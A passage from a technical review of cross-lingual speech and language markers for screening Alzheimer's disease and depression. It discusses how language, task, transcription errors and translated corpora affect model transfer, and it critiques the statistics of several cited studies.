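GroupDRO didn't help, and the AUC on NCMMSC was 0.504 instead of 0.520. The method can only even out differences among the training corpora, and none of those had NCMMSC's mixture of tasks. Because of the overlap, it also treated the Taiwanese speakers as part of two separate groups.

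The team's method adds a few simple markers called evidence anchors. For each held-out corpus, it ranks the 24 core markers by their average AUC in the training corpora and trains a classifier on the best four. The table compares this with other ways of choosing markers.

| Markers in the classifier | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Four with the best AUC in training | 0.629 | 0.588 |
| Four with the smallest p-values | 0.506 | 0.363 |
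| Four at random | 0.542 | 0.195 |
| All 24 core markers | 0.521 | 0.418 |
| All 70 markers | 0.538 | 0.395 |

Using more markers made the results worse, as expected if some markers reverse and cancel out others. The lowest scores, such as 0.195 and 0.363, are far enough below 0.5 to suggest real reversals rather than just missing signal. The four anchors avoided this. The best single marker did slightly better than the anchors on average (0.658), but the team could identify it only after seeing all the results. Transcript length alone reached 0.580.

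The selection doesn't require a marker to have the same direction in all the training corpora. In the three tests where NCMMSC was a training corpus, the four anchors included the share of silence, which reverses in NCMMSC. When NCMMSC was the test corpus, the anchors were average pause length, speech rate, the pronoun share and a measure of repeated vocabulary. Only the pronoun share was an anchor in all four tests.

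The final score is a weighted average of the anchor score and the XLM-R score:

$$s_\alpha = \alpha\, s_{\text{anchor}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{XLM-R}}$$

With equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$), the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.785. The largest gain was on TAUKADIAL, where the speaker overlap makes it hard to interpret, and the AUC on Pitt barely changed. With three quarters of the weight on the anchors, the AUC on NCMMSC rose from 0.520 to 0.615. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.095 includes zero (−0.004 to 0.195), although the team regards the gain as confirmation that the anchors help in difficult settings. Even if the gain is real, a patient in NCMMSC would get a higher risk score than a control only about six times in ten.

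## Pitch, rhythm and pauses across languages

Healthy speakers of different languages differ in pitch, speed and pausing. A model trained on English speech may therefore misclassify an ordinary feature of another language as a symptom.

### How healthy speakers differ

Mandarin, Cantonese, Thai and Vietnamese are tone languages, in which pitch distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "horse" with a low, dipping one. English speakers use pitch mainly for sentence intonation, for example to mark a question. A narrow pitch range is one of the most consistently reported signs of depression, according to the review *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*.

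Flat melody may be harder to detect in a tone language because the word tones keep the pitch moving. Suppose sentence melody moves the pitch with a standard deviation of 2 semitones, and word tones add independent movement of the same size. If depression halves the movement from melody, the total standard deviation in a language without tones falls from 2 to 1, a drop of 50%. In the tone language it falls from $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}=2.8$ to $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}=2.2$, a drop of only 21%. This assumes that depression doesn't affect word tones. *Effect of LSVT on Lexical Tone in Speakers with Parkinson's Disease* provides some evidence for this from another disorder, reporting that Cantonese patients kept their word tones relatively intact even though their speech was monotone.

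Normal speaking speed also varies by language. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* summarises a comparison of 17 languages in which a syllable carried between 5 and 8 bits of information, but speakers of every language conveyed about 39 bits per second. That implies a range of about 4.9 to 7.8 syllables per second. According to Dan Dediu, one of the researchers, quoted in Language Magazine, Japanese and Spanish have roughly one and a half times the syllable rate of Vietnamese and Thai. Rhythm differs as well. English speakers shorten unstressed syllables, including most function words, while Spanish speakers give their syllables more equal length.

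Campione and Veronis measured 4,614 pauses in recordings of people reading aloud in five European languages. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their pause counts and the length of the recordings.

| Language | Average pause (ms) | Pauses per minute | Share of silence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 487 | 17 | 14 |
| French | 530 | 22 | 20 |
| German | 490 | 14 | 11 |
| Italian | 487 | 18 | 15 |
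| Spanish | 619 | 17 | 18 |

The average pause is 0.13 seconds longer in Spanish than in English. One meta-analysis estimated that Alzheimer's disease lengthens pauses by 0.3 seconds, so the language difference is almost half as large as the disease's estimated effect. Pause length also depends on how fast someone chooses to read, as Werner, Trouvain and Möbius (2022) found when 46 speakers of six languages read a short passage at five speeds.

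A different baseline doesn't necessarily stop a model from ranking people correctly. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. If a new language shifts every speaker's measurements $x$ by the same amount $c$, the new score is

$$s' = w^\top(x+c) = s + w^\top c$$

If a new language shifts a marker equally for all speakers, a linear model's scores all move by the same amount, so the AUC doesn't change. But the old cut-off no longer works and may flag everyone or nobody. A decision tree can also rank people less well. For example, if it splits speakers at five syllables per second and no speaker of the new language is slower than that, the split no longer separates anyone. Performance drops more when the link between a marker and the disorder weakens or reverses, because then even a linear model ranks people less well.

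### From English to Spanish with the same picture

*Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (2025) tests whether markers learned from English speakers work in Spanish. The English speakers are 58 patients and 59 controls from the Pitt corpus, and the Spanish speakers are 47 patients and 47 controls from a hospital clinic in Chile. All 211 people described the Cookie Theft picture, so the task was the same in both languages. The study began with 440 people, then excluded 56 for faulty recordings or missing data and another 173 to make the groups similar in age, sex and education.

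The timing markers describe pauses, stretches of speech, and the duration and number of words and syllables. The word markers are the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, how specific the words are ("bulldog" is more specific than "animal"), and how much successive words differ in meaning. The team trained its models on 80% of the English speakers and tested them on the other 20% and on all the Spanish speakers. The table shows the AUCs.

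| Markers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The English test group had only about 23 people, and the differences between the three English scores aren't statistically significant. In Spanish, timing did significantly better than words or the combination. Adding the word markers probably hurt because the model had learned to rely on them in English. According to the team, timing worked because people with Alzheimer's disease take longer to find words in any language, whereas vocabulary differs between languages.

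The result is less certain than the significance tests suggest. The team tried 24 settings of the model and reported the one with the best AUC for each set of markers, so the published scores are somewhat too high. More importantly, when the team repeated the Spanish test with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, the order reversed. Words had an AUC of 0.60, while timing and the combination had at most 0.46. The speakers and markers were the same, so timing's advantage depends on the classifier.

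Age may also have helped the timing model. The English patients and controls were about the same age, but the Spanish patients averaged 70 and the Spanish controls 64, a gap that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Older people tend to speak more slowly, so a model that gives slow speakers a higher risk score would do better in the Spanish group even if it detected no disease.

The team also tried to predict patients' scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, orientation and language. In Spanish, the predictions from timing correlated with the actual scores at 0.39 but were typically off by 6.2 points. Giving every Spanish patient the average score of the English patients would have produced an error of only 4.4 points. Timing may therefore help rank Spanish patients by severity, but this model couldn't estimate how severe their impairment was.

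### The ADReSS-M competition

*An Overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 teams took part in this English-to-Greek test. The best system classified 40 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly (87.0%), the second best 38 (82.6%) and the organisers' baseline 34 (73.9%).

The English and Greek recordings differed not only in language but also in the picture being described and the file format, as the organisers distributed the English recordings as MP3 files and the Greek ones uncompressed. A system that does well must have coped with all these changes at once, so a success is easier to interpret than a failure.

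The winning team combined acoustic measurements with measures of disfluency, such as pauses, and trained its system to predict cognitive test scores as well as diagnoses. The team found that the disfluency measures worked better than the acoustic ones. The second team used standard acoustic measurements together with age, sex and education, and mixed English and Greek examples during training. Its system correctly identified 16 of the 22 patients and 22 of the 24 controls.

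Luz and colleagues conclude that disfluency markers are effective and carry over between languages, but the other results are less encouraging. The third-place team also used pauses but only matched the baseline, and the fourth-place team, which used pauses and word durations, classified 69.6% of the speakers correctly. With 46 test speakers, the 95% confidence interval for the winner's 87.0% accuracy runs from about 74% to 94%. That score was also the best of many attempts, since each team could submit five.

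### Depression in English, Spanish and Dutch

For depression, the best evidence on individual markers comes from RADAR-MDD, a study of people with a history of depression in the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands. *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* (Cummins, Dineley and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings that participants made on their phones every two weeks for up to 18 months. Everyone used the same app for the same two tasks: reading aloud part of a fable in their own language, then talking about something they were looking forward to. They also filled in the PHQ-8 each time. Of 585 participants, 461 provided usable recordings.

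When reading aloud, people with more severe depressive symptoms spoke more slowly in all three languages. Speaking one standard deviation faster was associated with a PHQ-8 score 0.20 points lower in the UK, 0.44 lower in the Netherlands and 0.27 lower in Spain. People with more severe symptoms also read more quietly in all three countries, though recorded loudness depends partly on how someone holds the phone.

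These associations are consistent but very small. Even in the Netherlands, someone speaking two standard deviations slower than average would have a predicted score less than one point higher on a 0-to-24 scale. The study had no healthy controls, so it doesn't show how well speed separates depressed people from healthy ones.

Slow speech was a less reliable sign of severity when participants chose their own words. It was still associated with more severe symptoms in the UK and the Netherlands, but Cummins and colleagues found no evidence of this in Spain. Pauses were clearly linked to severity only in the UK. They suggest that this link may be specific to English-speaking countries. Sample size is a simpler explanation. The UK had 325 participants, compared with 143 in Spain and 117 in the Netherlands, and several pause measures showed similar but uncertain trends in the smaller groups.

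Flat pitch performed worst as a sign of depression, since pitch varied less in more depressed people only in the Dutch free speech. None of these three languages uses tone to distinguish ordinary words the way Mandarin does, so word tones can't be the only reason a rule about flat pitch fails.

Whole models also transfer moderately well between related languages. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) used English recordings from the general population and German recordings from people with multiple sclerosis. They reached a balanced accuracy of 66%, although multiple sclerosis can itself affect speech.

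### Depression in English and Mandarin

Pattanayak and colleagues tried to transfer from English to a tone language. They took English interviews from E-DAIC and Mandarin recordings of 52 people from MODMA, cut them into three-second segments, and represented each segment with a frozen WavLM network. They then trained a small network on top with a contrastive method, which moves segments with the same diagnosis closer together, whichever language they are in. For segment $i$, the contrastive part of the loss is

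$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's representation of the segment, $P(i)$ is the set of other segments in the training batch with the same diagnosis, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is low when $z_i$ is more similar to the segments in $P(i)$ than to the rest. An ordinary classification loss makes up the other half of the training objective.

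Zero-shot transfer from English to Mandarin failed almost completely. In a test on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed, two linear classifiers trained only on English labelled all ten healthy, and the small network identified one of the five depressed speakers. English and Mandarin speakers may express depression differently, or Mandarin may simply shift all the scores downwards. In the second case, a cut-off learned in English would miss the depressed speakers even if they still had the highest scores. AUCs could have distinguished the two explanations, but the team reports none for this test.

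In their main test, Pattanayak and colleagues held out each of the 52 Mandarin speakers in turn, so the models could learn from the others. The F1 score for the depressed class was 0.640 with the contrastive method and 0.622 without it. Because 23 of the 52 speakers are depressed, labelling everyone depressed would score 0.613, which is close to both results. A linear support vector machine reached 0.762. The scores imply that the contrastive method and the support vector machine each found 16 of the 23 depressed speakers, but that the contrastive method wrongly flagged 11 healthy people and the support vector machine only three.

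The team also reports that a larger version of WavLM transfers worse, perhaps because it specialises more in English. In the ten-speaker test, with both languages in the training data, the contrastive method's F1 fell from 0.488 with the smaller version to 0.210 with the larger one. The team considers this finding robust because the confidence intervals don't overlap. However, the intervals are so narrow that the team must have treated the 2,394 test segments as independent, although they come from only ten people. In the 52-speaker test, the larger version lowered the scores of both linear classifiers but raised the contrastive method's score from 0.640 to 0.691.

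In the 52-speaker test, speaker leakage affected scores more than the choice of method did. It raised the Mandarin F1 by 0.23, while the best and worst methods with the smaller WavLM differed by 0.14. In English, leakage raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.89.

*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same Mandarin corpus, but with a model trained from scratch on Mandarin, using a network design that had worked on Italian. With separate speakers for training and testing, the average F1 was between 82% and 85%, depending on which interview questions were combined with the reading task. The 89.6% in the abstract is the best of 50 runs. These results show that a model trained on speakers of a tone language can detect depression in that language, but not that a model trained on Italian could do so.

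The team also compared the model's scores with brain activity in 33 of the Mandarin speakers. Those with higher scores had less activity in the alpha band, a range of slow brain waves, just after they saw fearful faces, with correlations between −0.37 and −0.49. But patients and controls differed in this activity, and the model had learned to separate the two groups, so the scores and brain activity would correlate even if they were unrelated within each group. Tao and colleagues had no comparable brain data for Italian speakers, and they describe the connection between the brain findings and robustness across languages as speculative.

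### Why the evidence on timing conflicts

In Alzheimer's disease, timing features transferred better than word-based features from English to Spanish. But *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* compared four corpora and found that timing markers were among the least stable, while the shares of pronouns and function words kept the same direction of effect.

Language alone can't explain this instability. NCMMSC and Chou are both Mandarin corpora, but patients had a higher speech rate than controls in NCMMSC and a lower one in Chou. In Pitt, an English corpus, patients had a higher rate than controls, as in NCMMSC.

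Differences in task explain part of the conflict. The English and Spanish speakers described the same picture, whereas NCMMSC mixes several tasks, and it is the only one of the four corpora in which patients were silent for a smaller share of the recording than controls. But task differences can't explain the conflict in speech rate. Patients spoke faster than controls in Pitt and slower in Chou, although both corpora consist of picture descriptions.

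Differences in how researchers measure silence could also reverse the direction of a marker. Suppose a patient speaks for 30 seconds and is silent for 20, and the examiner spends another 10 seconds encouraging her. With the examiner's speech removed, she is silent for 40% of the time. If the software counts the examiner's voice as speech, that falls to 33%. A control who needed no encouragement and was silent for 35% of the time would then seem to pause more than she did. The English–Spanish team removed examiners' voices by hand and used the same method to detect pauses in both languages. The four-corpus study doesn't mention removing examiners' voices.

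The two studies also divide markers into "timing" and "words" differently. The English–Spanish study left pronouns and function words out of its word markers, which were the markers that stayed stable in the four corpora. The English–Spanish study's best timing result in Spanish came from stop words (common words such as "the" and "it", mostly function words and pronouns), and its timing set included the number of these words as well as their duration. Part of what transferred as "timing" may have been heavier use of function words, which is a word marker in the four-corpus study. Testing durations and counts separately would show whether it was.

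Other comparisons don't consistently favour one kind of marker. Luz and colleagues cite an English–French study by Lindsay and colleagues in which markers of meaning carried over best and non-verbal features of speech poorly. The winning system's result in ADReSS-M suggests the opposite, and the English–Spanish data support either conclusion, depending on the classifier. The evidence shows at most that timing sometimes transfers when the task and the method of measurement stay the same.

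In *Speech and language markers of cognitive decline and neurodegeneration*, Nowenstein, Baek and colleagues (2025) are running a fairer test, comparing picture descriptions by 77 Icelandic, 106 Korean and 174 English speakers. Tests for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, confirmed the patients' diagnoses. The team expects pauses to carry over across languages better than the share of pronouns, partly because Korean speakers often leave pronouns out. They were still analysing the data when they presented the project in September 2025.

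## Words, transcripts and text models across languages

Grammar can change word-based markers in ways other than pronoun dropping. Languages use different numbers and kinds of words to express the same thought, so a word count that suggests Alzheimer's disease in English may be normal in another language. Automatic transcription also introduces errors, more often for some speakers than for others.

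### How grammar changes word counts

*Connected Speech Characteristics of Bengali Speakers With Alzheimer's Disease* (Bose, Dash and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "āmār mā bijñāni" ("My mother is a scientist") followed by "iunivārsitite kāj karen" ("Works at the university"). The Bengali speaker can leave out "she" because the context makes it clear, and doesn't need separate words for "is", "a", "at" or "the". Pronouns and other function words make up six of the ten words in the full English version (my, is, a, she, at, the) but only one of the six in Bengali (āmār, "my"), so their share falls from 60% to 17% although the content is the same. English speakers with Alzheimer's disease tend to use a larger share of function words than healthy speakers, so a cut-off learned from English speech could classify almost every Bengali speaker as healthy.

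Word endings affect measures of vocabulary. "The boy sees the dog and the dog sees the boy" has 11 words, five of them different, so the ratio of different words to all words is 0.45. The Finnish translation, "poika näkee koiran ja koira näkee pojan", has no articles, and its nouns change form depending on who sees whom. Six of its seven words are different, so the ratio is 0.86. Software can reduce words to their basic forms before counting, but only if it handles the language well.

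In Mandarin, which is written without spaces, the word count depends on where the software puts word boundaries. It can treat "xǐwǎn" ("wash dishes") as one word or two. Bengali repeats words in ordinary expressions such as "din din" ("day by day"), from "din" ("day"). A program that counts repeated words as a symptom would count these expressions, so Bose and colleagues excluded them.

Grammar may even reverse how a marker changes with disease, and the share of pronouns is a possible example. Bose and colleagues asked six Bengali speakers with Alzheimer's disease and eight controls to tell the story of a picture book. The patients used fewer pronouns than the controls, whereas English-speaking patients typically use more. One possible reason is that an English speaker who can't think of a noun has to say "it" or "she", while a Bengali speaker can often leave the pronoun out.

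But Italian speakers can also drop pronouns, and *Changes in Pronoun Use a Decade before Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Dementia* cites evidence that Italian patients use more of them, as English and German patients do. Pronoun dropping alone therefore doesn't determine whether patients use more or fewer pronouns. The Bengali result comes from only 14 speakers, so it could also be due to chance or to the storytelling task.

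### Markers shared by English and French

In *Language Impairment in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Lindsay, Tröger and König (2021) made an early attempt to find word markers that work in more than one language. They compared 106 English speakers from ADReSS with 47 French speakers from a memory clinic in Nice, all describing the Cookie Theft picture. The table shows group averages for some of their 377 measurements.

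| Marker | English controls | English patients | French controls | French patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different picture elements named | 10.9 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Nouns, share of words | 18% | 14% | 19% | 15% |
| Pronouns, share of words | 7% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Auxiliary verbs, share of words | 10% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| Punctuation marks | 15.2 | 20.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The number of picture elements that speakers mentioned, such as the boy, the stool and the sink, was the clearest marker shared by both languages. It depends little on grammar, though researchers need a list of acceptable words for each picture and language. Patients also used more pronouns than healthy speakers in both languages, but healthy French speakers used more than English-speaking patients. A cut-off of 8%, halfway between the two English-speaking groups, would flag the average healthy French speaker. Part of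 the difference between the languages may come from phrases such as "il y a" ("there is"), in which grammar software can label two of the three words as pronouns.

The results for auxiliary verbs and punctuation changed direction. The punctuation result probably reflects how the transcribers worked, since they decide where punctuation goes. The French result for auxiliary verbs was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, so that reversal could be due to chance.

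None of the 208 acoustic measurements remained significant in both languages after this correction. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that signs of impaired meaning generalize best, but they never trained a model on one language and tested it on the other. They selected 30 markers that were significant in both languages before correction, including the three that reversed, and reached AUCs of about 0.85 within each language. These scores are too high because the data used to select the markers included the test speakers.

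More recent data also support counting what people mention. *Generalizability of digital speech and language assessments in MCI/mild AD* (De Lillo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed picture descriptions by 244 Danish, German, Dutch and Spanish patients. In all four languages, patients who named more objects tended to score better on a general cognitive test, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.42. Correlations among the speech markers, including the ratio of pronouns to nouns, also mostly had the same direction across languages. Object counts therefore tracked severity, but the study had no healthy controls, so it could not show whether they can identify patients. The researchers work for a company that develops cognitive tests and for the drug company whose trial supplied the data.

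### Errors in automatic transcripts

A text model can only use the words that the recogniser writes down. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words and $N$ the number of words in a human transcript. The measure counts every mistake equally, but some matter more for screening. Recognisers trained on tidy transcripts often leave out "um" and false starts, which can be signs of word-finding trouble. They can also invent text, for instance during a long pause, and make a halting speaker look fluent.

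Speech recognisers work better in languages with plenty of training data. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues' *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) also cites higher error rates for older adults, people with non-standard accents or dialects, and some groups of second-language speakers. Their own study used recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, Whisper's error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for controls, but no higher for people with MCI. Since everyone read the same commands, differences in word choice can't explain the gap.

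In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) measured transcription errors for 208 German speakers from nine memory clinics, all recorded on the same model of iPad. The table gives the word error rates for the large version of Whisper.

| Speaking task | Controls (%) | MCI (%) | Dementia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Describing a picture | 7.6 | 10.5 | 18.5 |
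| Retelling the story | 10.8 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Naming animals | 13.9 | 21.6 | 18.9 |

The same version of Whisper had an error rate of 46% on the English picture descriptions in ADReSS, even though English dominates its training data. The ADReSS recordings date from the 1980s, and the two studies prepared their transcripts differently before comparing them. A difference in error rates between two corpora may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

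Transcription errors affect some markers less than others. Braun and colleagues found that animal counts from automatic transcripts correlated at 0.99 with counts from human transcripts. These counts depend only on the animal names being transcribed correctly, so errors in other words don't matter. The share of pronouns is more easily distorted, because pronouns are short and easy to miss.

The choice of speech recogniser can also affect detection. In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, Samanta (2026) transcribed the 166 ADReSSo training recordings with two versions of Whisper and changed nothing else. With the larger version, balanced accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.5% for one word-count classifier and from 74.9% to 77.6% for another. The reported p-values overstate the certainty of these gains because they come from 25 test rounds that reuse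 the same people.

The words this classifier associated with Alzheimer's disease included "tell", "going", "picture" and "okay". Samanta interprets them as signs of vague speech, but the first three also appear in the examiners' instruction, "Tell me everything you see going on in this picture". The study transcribed whole recordings and doesn't describe removing the examiner's speech. A better recogniser may have helped partly by transcribing the examiner more accurately.

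### When errors help detection

Mistakes in a transcript can be informative if the recogniser makes more of them for patients. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Manual Transcripts* with 18 recognisers, each in its original form and after further training on other recordings from the same archive. This produced 36 automatic transcripts of every ADReSS recording. The team represented each transcript with BERT, a language model pre-trained on English, and trained a classifier on the result.

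Human transcripts gave an accuracy of 81.7%. Of the 36 sets of automatic transcripts, seven gave a higher accuracy, two gave the same and 27 gave a lower one. The highest accuracy, 84.6%, came from a set with an error rate of 29%, while the set with the lowest error rate, 26%, gave only 79.2%. Even a recogniser with an error rate of 69% gave an accuracy of 76%.

The best set's advantage over human transcripts is between one and two of the 48 test speakers, and it is the best of 36 attempts, so it could easily be luck. Liu and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. The automatic transcripts of patients had fewer words, shorter sentences and a larger share of hesitations and repetitions than the human ones. When a recogniser drops words that a patient pronounced unclearly, it exaggerates a real difference between patients and controls.

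Many recognisers also include a language model that favours likely word sequences, which could correct speech errors that are signs of the disease. *Influence of ASR and Language Model on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, an entry in the 2021 ADReSSo competition, tested this by switching the language model off. Accuracy rose from 73% to 76% on the 71 test speakers, a difference of two people, but fell from 78% to 72% on the ADReSS training speakers, so the effect of such corrections remains unclear.

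The same study found an average error rate of 57% for patients and 29% for controls. Dementia probably causes part of this gap, since Braun and colleagues also found a gap when the recording equipment was uniform. But the diagnosis-linked noise in the Pitt recordings may contribute too. If it does, even a model trained only on automatic transcripts can pick up differences in recording conditions.

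A model that relies on transcription errors is also likely to transfer poorly. In the German corpus, the transcription error rate was about the same for healthy people retelling a story as for people with MCI describing a picture. A new accent or a worse microphone could also raise the error rate, and the model would then mistake healthy speakers for patients.

### English transcripts translated into Filipino

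When a study compares speakers of two languages, the people and the recordings differ as well as the language. Floresca, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Forgotten Words* by having 2,000 English transcripts translated into Filipino by hand. The transcripts came from DementiaBank, the dementia section of the TalkBank archive, and half were from people with dementia. The translators were told to keep repetitions, hesitations and false starts. The English and Filipino versions together make 4,000 transcripts, none of which came from Filipino patients.

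The table shows macro-F1 for a simple word-count model and four language models.

| Model | Pre-training language | English to English | English to Filipino | Filipino to English | Both to Filipino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | none | 0.930 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.976 |
| BERT | English | 0.952 | 0.455 | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| NeoBERT | English | 0.952 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.983 |
| XLM-R | 100 languages | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.825 | 0.990 |
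| RoBERTa-Tagalog | Filipino | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.769 | 0.988 |

The detailed results imply that BERT, which scored 0.455 after training on English, labelled all 1,000 Filipino dementia transcripts and about 880 of the 1,000 healthy ones as dementia, rather than guessing at random. The paper gives its sensitivity on Filipino as 0.931, but the columns for the two languages appear to be swapped, and only 1.000 fits the other scores. BERT may have treated unfamiliar words as disordered speech. If it still ranks patients above controls, a new cut-off would recover much of the loss, but the study doesn't report the AUC needed to check this.

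XLM-R lost only about one point in the same test. RoBERTa-Tagalog did almost as well, which is surprising for a model pre-trained on Filipino. Floresca and colleagues attribute this to the many English words in everyday Filipino. The word-count model's score of 0.649 supports their explanation, because that model can use only words that are spelled the same in both languages.

All four language models scored between 0.983 and 0.990 on Filipino when trained on both languages. Floresca and colleagues conclude that the languages in the training data matter more than the model's design. This fits the pattern in the table, but the scores are probably too high.

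The study doesn't explain how it obtained its 2,000 transcripts. The Cookie Theft part of Pitt has only 549 recordings, 243 of them from controls, so the 1,000 healthy transcripts must include some from other corpora or tasks, or several pieces of the same recording. The study also doesn't mention keeping each person's transcripts together when dividing the data. Its word-count model reached 0.930 on English, well above the 78% that Samanta obtained with a similar classifier on automatic transcripts.

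Translation is another source of leakage. In each round of the English-to-Filipino test, the models were trained on 90% of the English transcripts and tested on all 2,000 Filipino ones, so nine in ten test transcripts were translations of training transcripts. A multilingual model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, so XLM-R could have recognised some of the content instead of the signs of dementia. The bilingual test has the same weakness unless the team kept each transcript and its translation in the same part of the data, which the study doesn't report.

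The translations were also easier to classify than the originals. When trained and tested within one language, XLM-R scored 0.986 on the Filipino translations and 0.948 on the English originals. Translation can't add information about the speaker, but it may have removed irrelevant variation or introduced clues to the diagnosis, for example if different translators handled the two groups.

### Two more translated corpora

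A month later, Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, reported an F1 of 82% "across all languages" for English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They had trained that model on all four languages, so the 82% doesn't measure transfer to a new one. They also trained XLM-R on three languages at a time and tested it on the fourth.

| Test language | Source of the transcripts | F1, trained on the same language (%) | F1, trained on the other three (%) |
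|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pitt | 85 | 76 |
| Arabic | Pitt, translated by GPT-4 and corrected by people | 82 | 71 |
| Hindi | Pitt, translated by people | 82 | 61 |
| Chinese | Mandarin speakers | not tested | 96 |

The Arabic and Hindi transcripts are both translations of Pitt, so the data for three of the four languages comes from the same American patients. The Chinese score is the highest but the least informative, because the Chinese data has no speakers without dementia and a model that flags everyone would score 100%. The team says this is also why it couldn't train a Chinese-only model.

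The other transfer scores are hard to interpret because the study doesn't specify which kind of F1 it reports. If it is the F1 for the dementia class, labeling every speaker as having dementia would score 72% on the Arabic set and 77% on the Hindi set, more than the model scored on either. If it is an average over both classes, the model learned something that transfers.

Abdelhalim and colleagues report that no participant appeared in both the training and test sets, but they don't make clear whether this was also true across translations when they held out a whole language. Their transfer scores are far below the 0.936 that XLM-R reached in Filipino. Stricter separation of speakers could be one reason, although the two studies also used different transcripts and training languages.

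### What a translation preserves

Translating a transcript into Filipino keeps the patient, diagnosis and content the same. When BERT fails on the translation, the cause must be either how it handles Filipino text or something the translators changed. A clinic can therefore use translated transcripts to rule out a model that can't process the local language.

A good score on translated transcripts is less informative, because a translation preserves the way English-speaking patients talk. If researchers translated Pitt into Bengali and kept the patients' many pronouns, a model trained on the result would learn that pronouns suggest dementia. If real Bengali patients use fewer pronouns than controls, as in the small study by Bose and colleagues, this rule would make the model less likely to diagnose them correctly. Translated transcripts also can't show how bilingual patients in Manila mix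 Filipino and English, or how well a speech recogniser would transcribe that mixed speech.

Results from real Greek speakers suggest that these omissions matter. In the FEND benchmark, the multilingual text model mE5-Large scored about 11 points lower on the Greek speakers in ADReSS-M than on the English speakers in ADReSSo. XLM-R scored one point lower on Filipino translations than on the original English transcripts. The models and scores aren't directly comparable, and leakage may have made the Filipino drop look smaller than it was. Still, most of the Greek drop may have come from differences in the patients, picture and transcripts rather than from how well the model handles Greek.

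## The speaking task and the interviewer

The Greek speakers in ADReSS-M described a different picture from the English speakers. In many other comparisons, the whole task changes with the language. *ASR-Agnostic Multimodal Spectrotemporal Modeling for Early Dementia Detection* (2026) uses English picture descriptions, Slovak recordings that combine object naming with picture description, and Spanish recordings of people reading *Don Quixote* aloud. If a model worked on the English recordings and failed on the Spanish ones, either the language or the task could be responsible.

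### What each task demands

To describe a picture, a speaker has to notice what matters, put it in order, remember what she has already mentioned and find the right words. Alzheimer's disease can interfere with any of these steps. A patient might leave out the overflowing sink, mention the boy twice or call the stool "that thing".

Reading aloud removes most of these demands. *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) describes reading as requiring little or no planning of what to say next. Someone who struggles to find words may therefore read fairly well, although slow or flat speech can still be heard.

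Story recall depends mainly on memory. In word fluency tasks, people search their vocabulary by meaning when they name animals and by sound when they list words that begin with P. In conversation, speakers can steer towards familiar topics and the other person can help them. Both may hide problems that describing a picture would expose.

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *PROCESS-2*, recorded 400 British participants (200 controls, 150 with MCI and 50 with dementia) doing three of these tasks for a virtual interviewer. Each participant named animals, named words beginning with P and described the Cookie Theft picture. The team turned each transcript into a text embedding and measured its distance from the average control's. These distances differed between the groups for animals (p = 0.0003) and the picture (p = 0.002), but not clearly for words beginning with P (p = 0.16). Both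 the dementia and MCI groups differed from controls in animal naming, but only the dementia group clearly did in picture description. The same measure applied to the audio showed no significant difference in any task, though a trained classifier might detect differences that a simple distance misses.

A time limit can also make recording duration useless as a marker. The word fluency recordings lasted about 60 seconds in every group because the task stops after a minute. Picture descriptions had no strict limit and averaged 62 seconds for people with dementia and 75 seconds for controls, so total duration might help distinguish the groups in that task (p = 0.056).

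### The vocabulary of one picture

*Beyond Plain Demos* (2025) points out that people who describe the same picture produce very similar transcripts. A text model therefore has to rely on small differences, such as how many elements of the picture someone mentions.

Suppose a model lowers the dementia score each time a speaker mentions one of these elements. If another clinic shows a picture of a family dinner, hardly anyone will mention a sink, a stool or cookies. Every speaker will seem to have left out more than a typical patient, and the model will flag them all. A new cut-off won't help, because these words no longer separate patients from controls. Text embeddings may reduce the problem by treating related words as similar, but they also represent the topic.

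### Changing the task in dementia research

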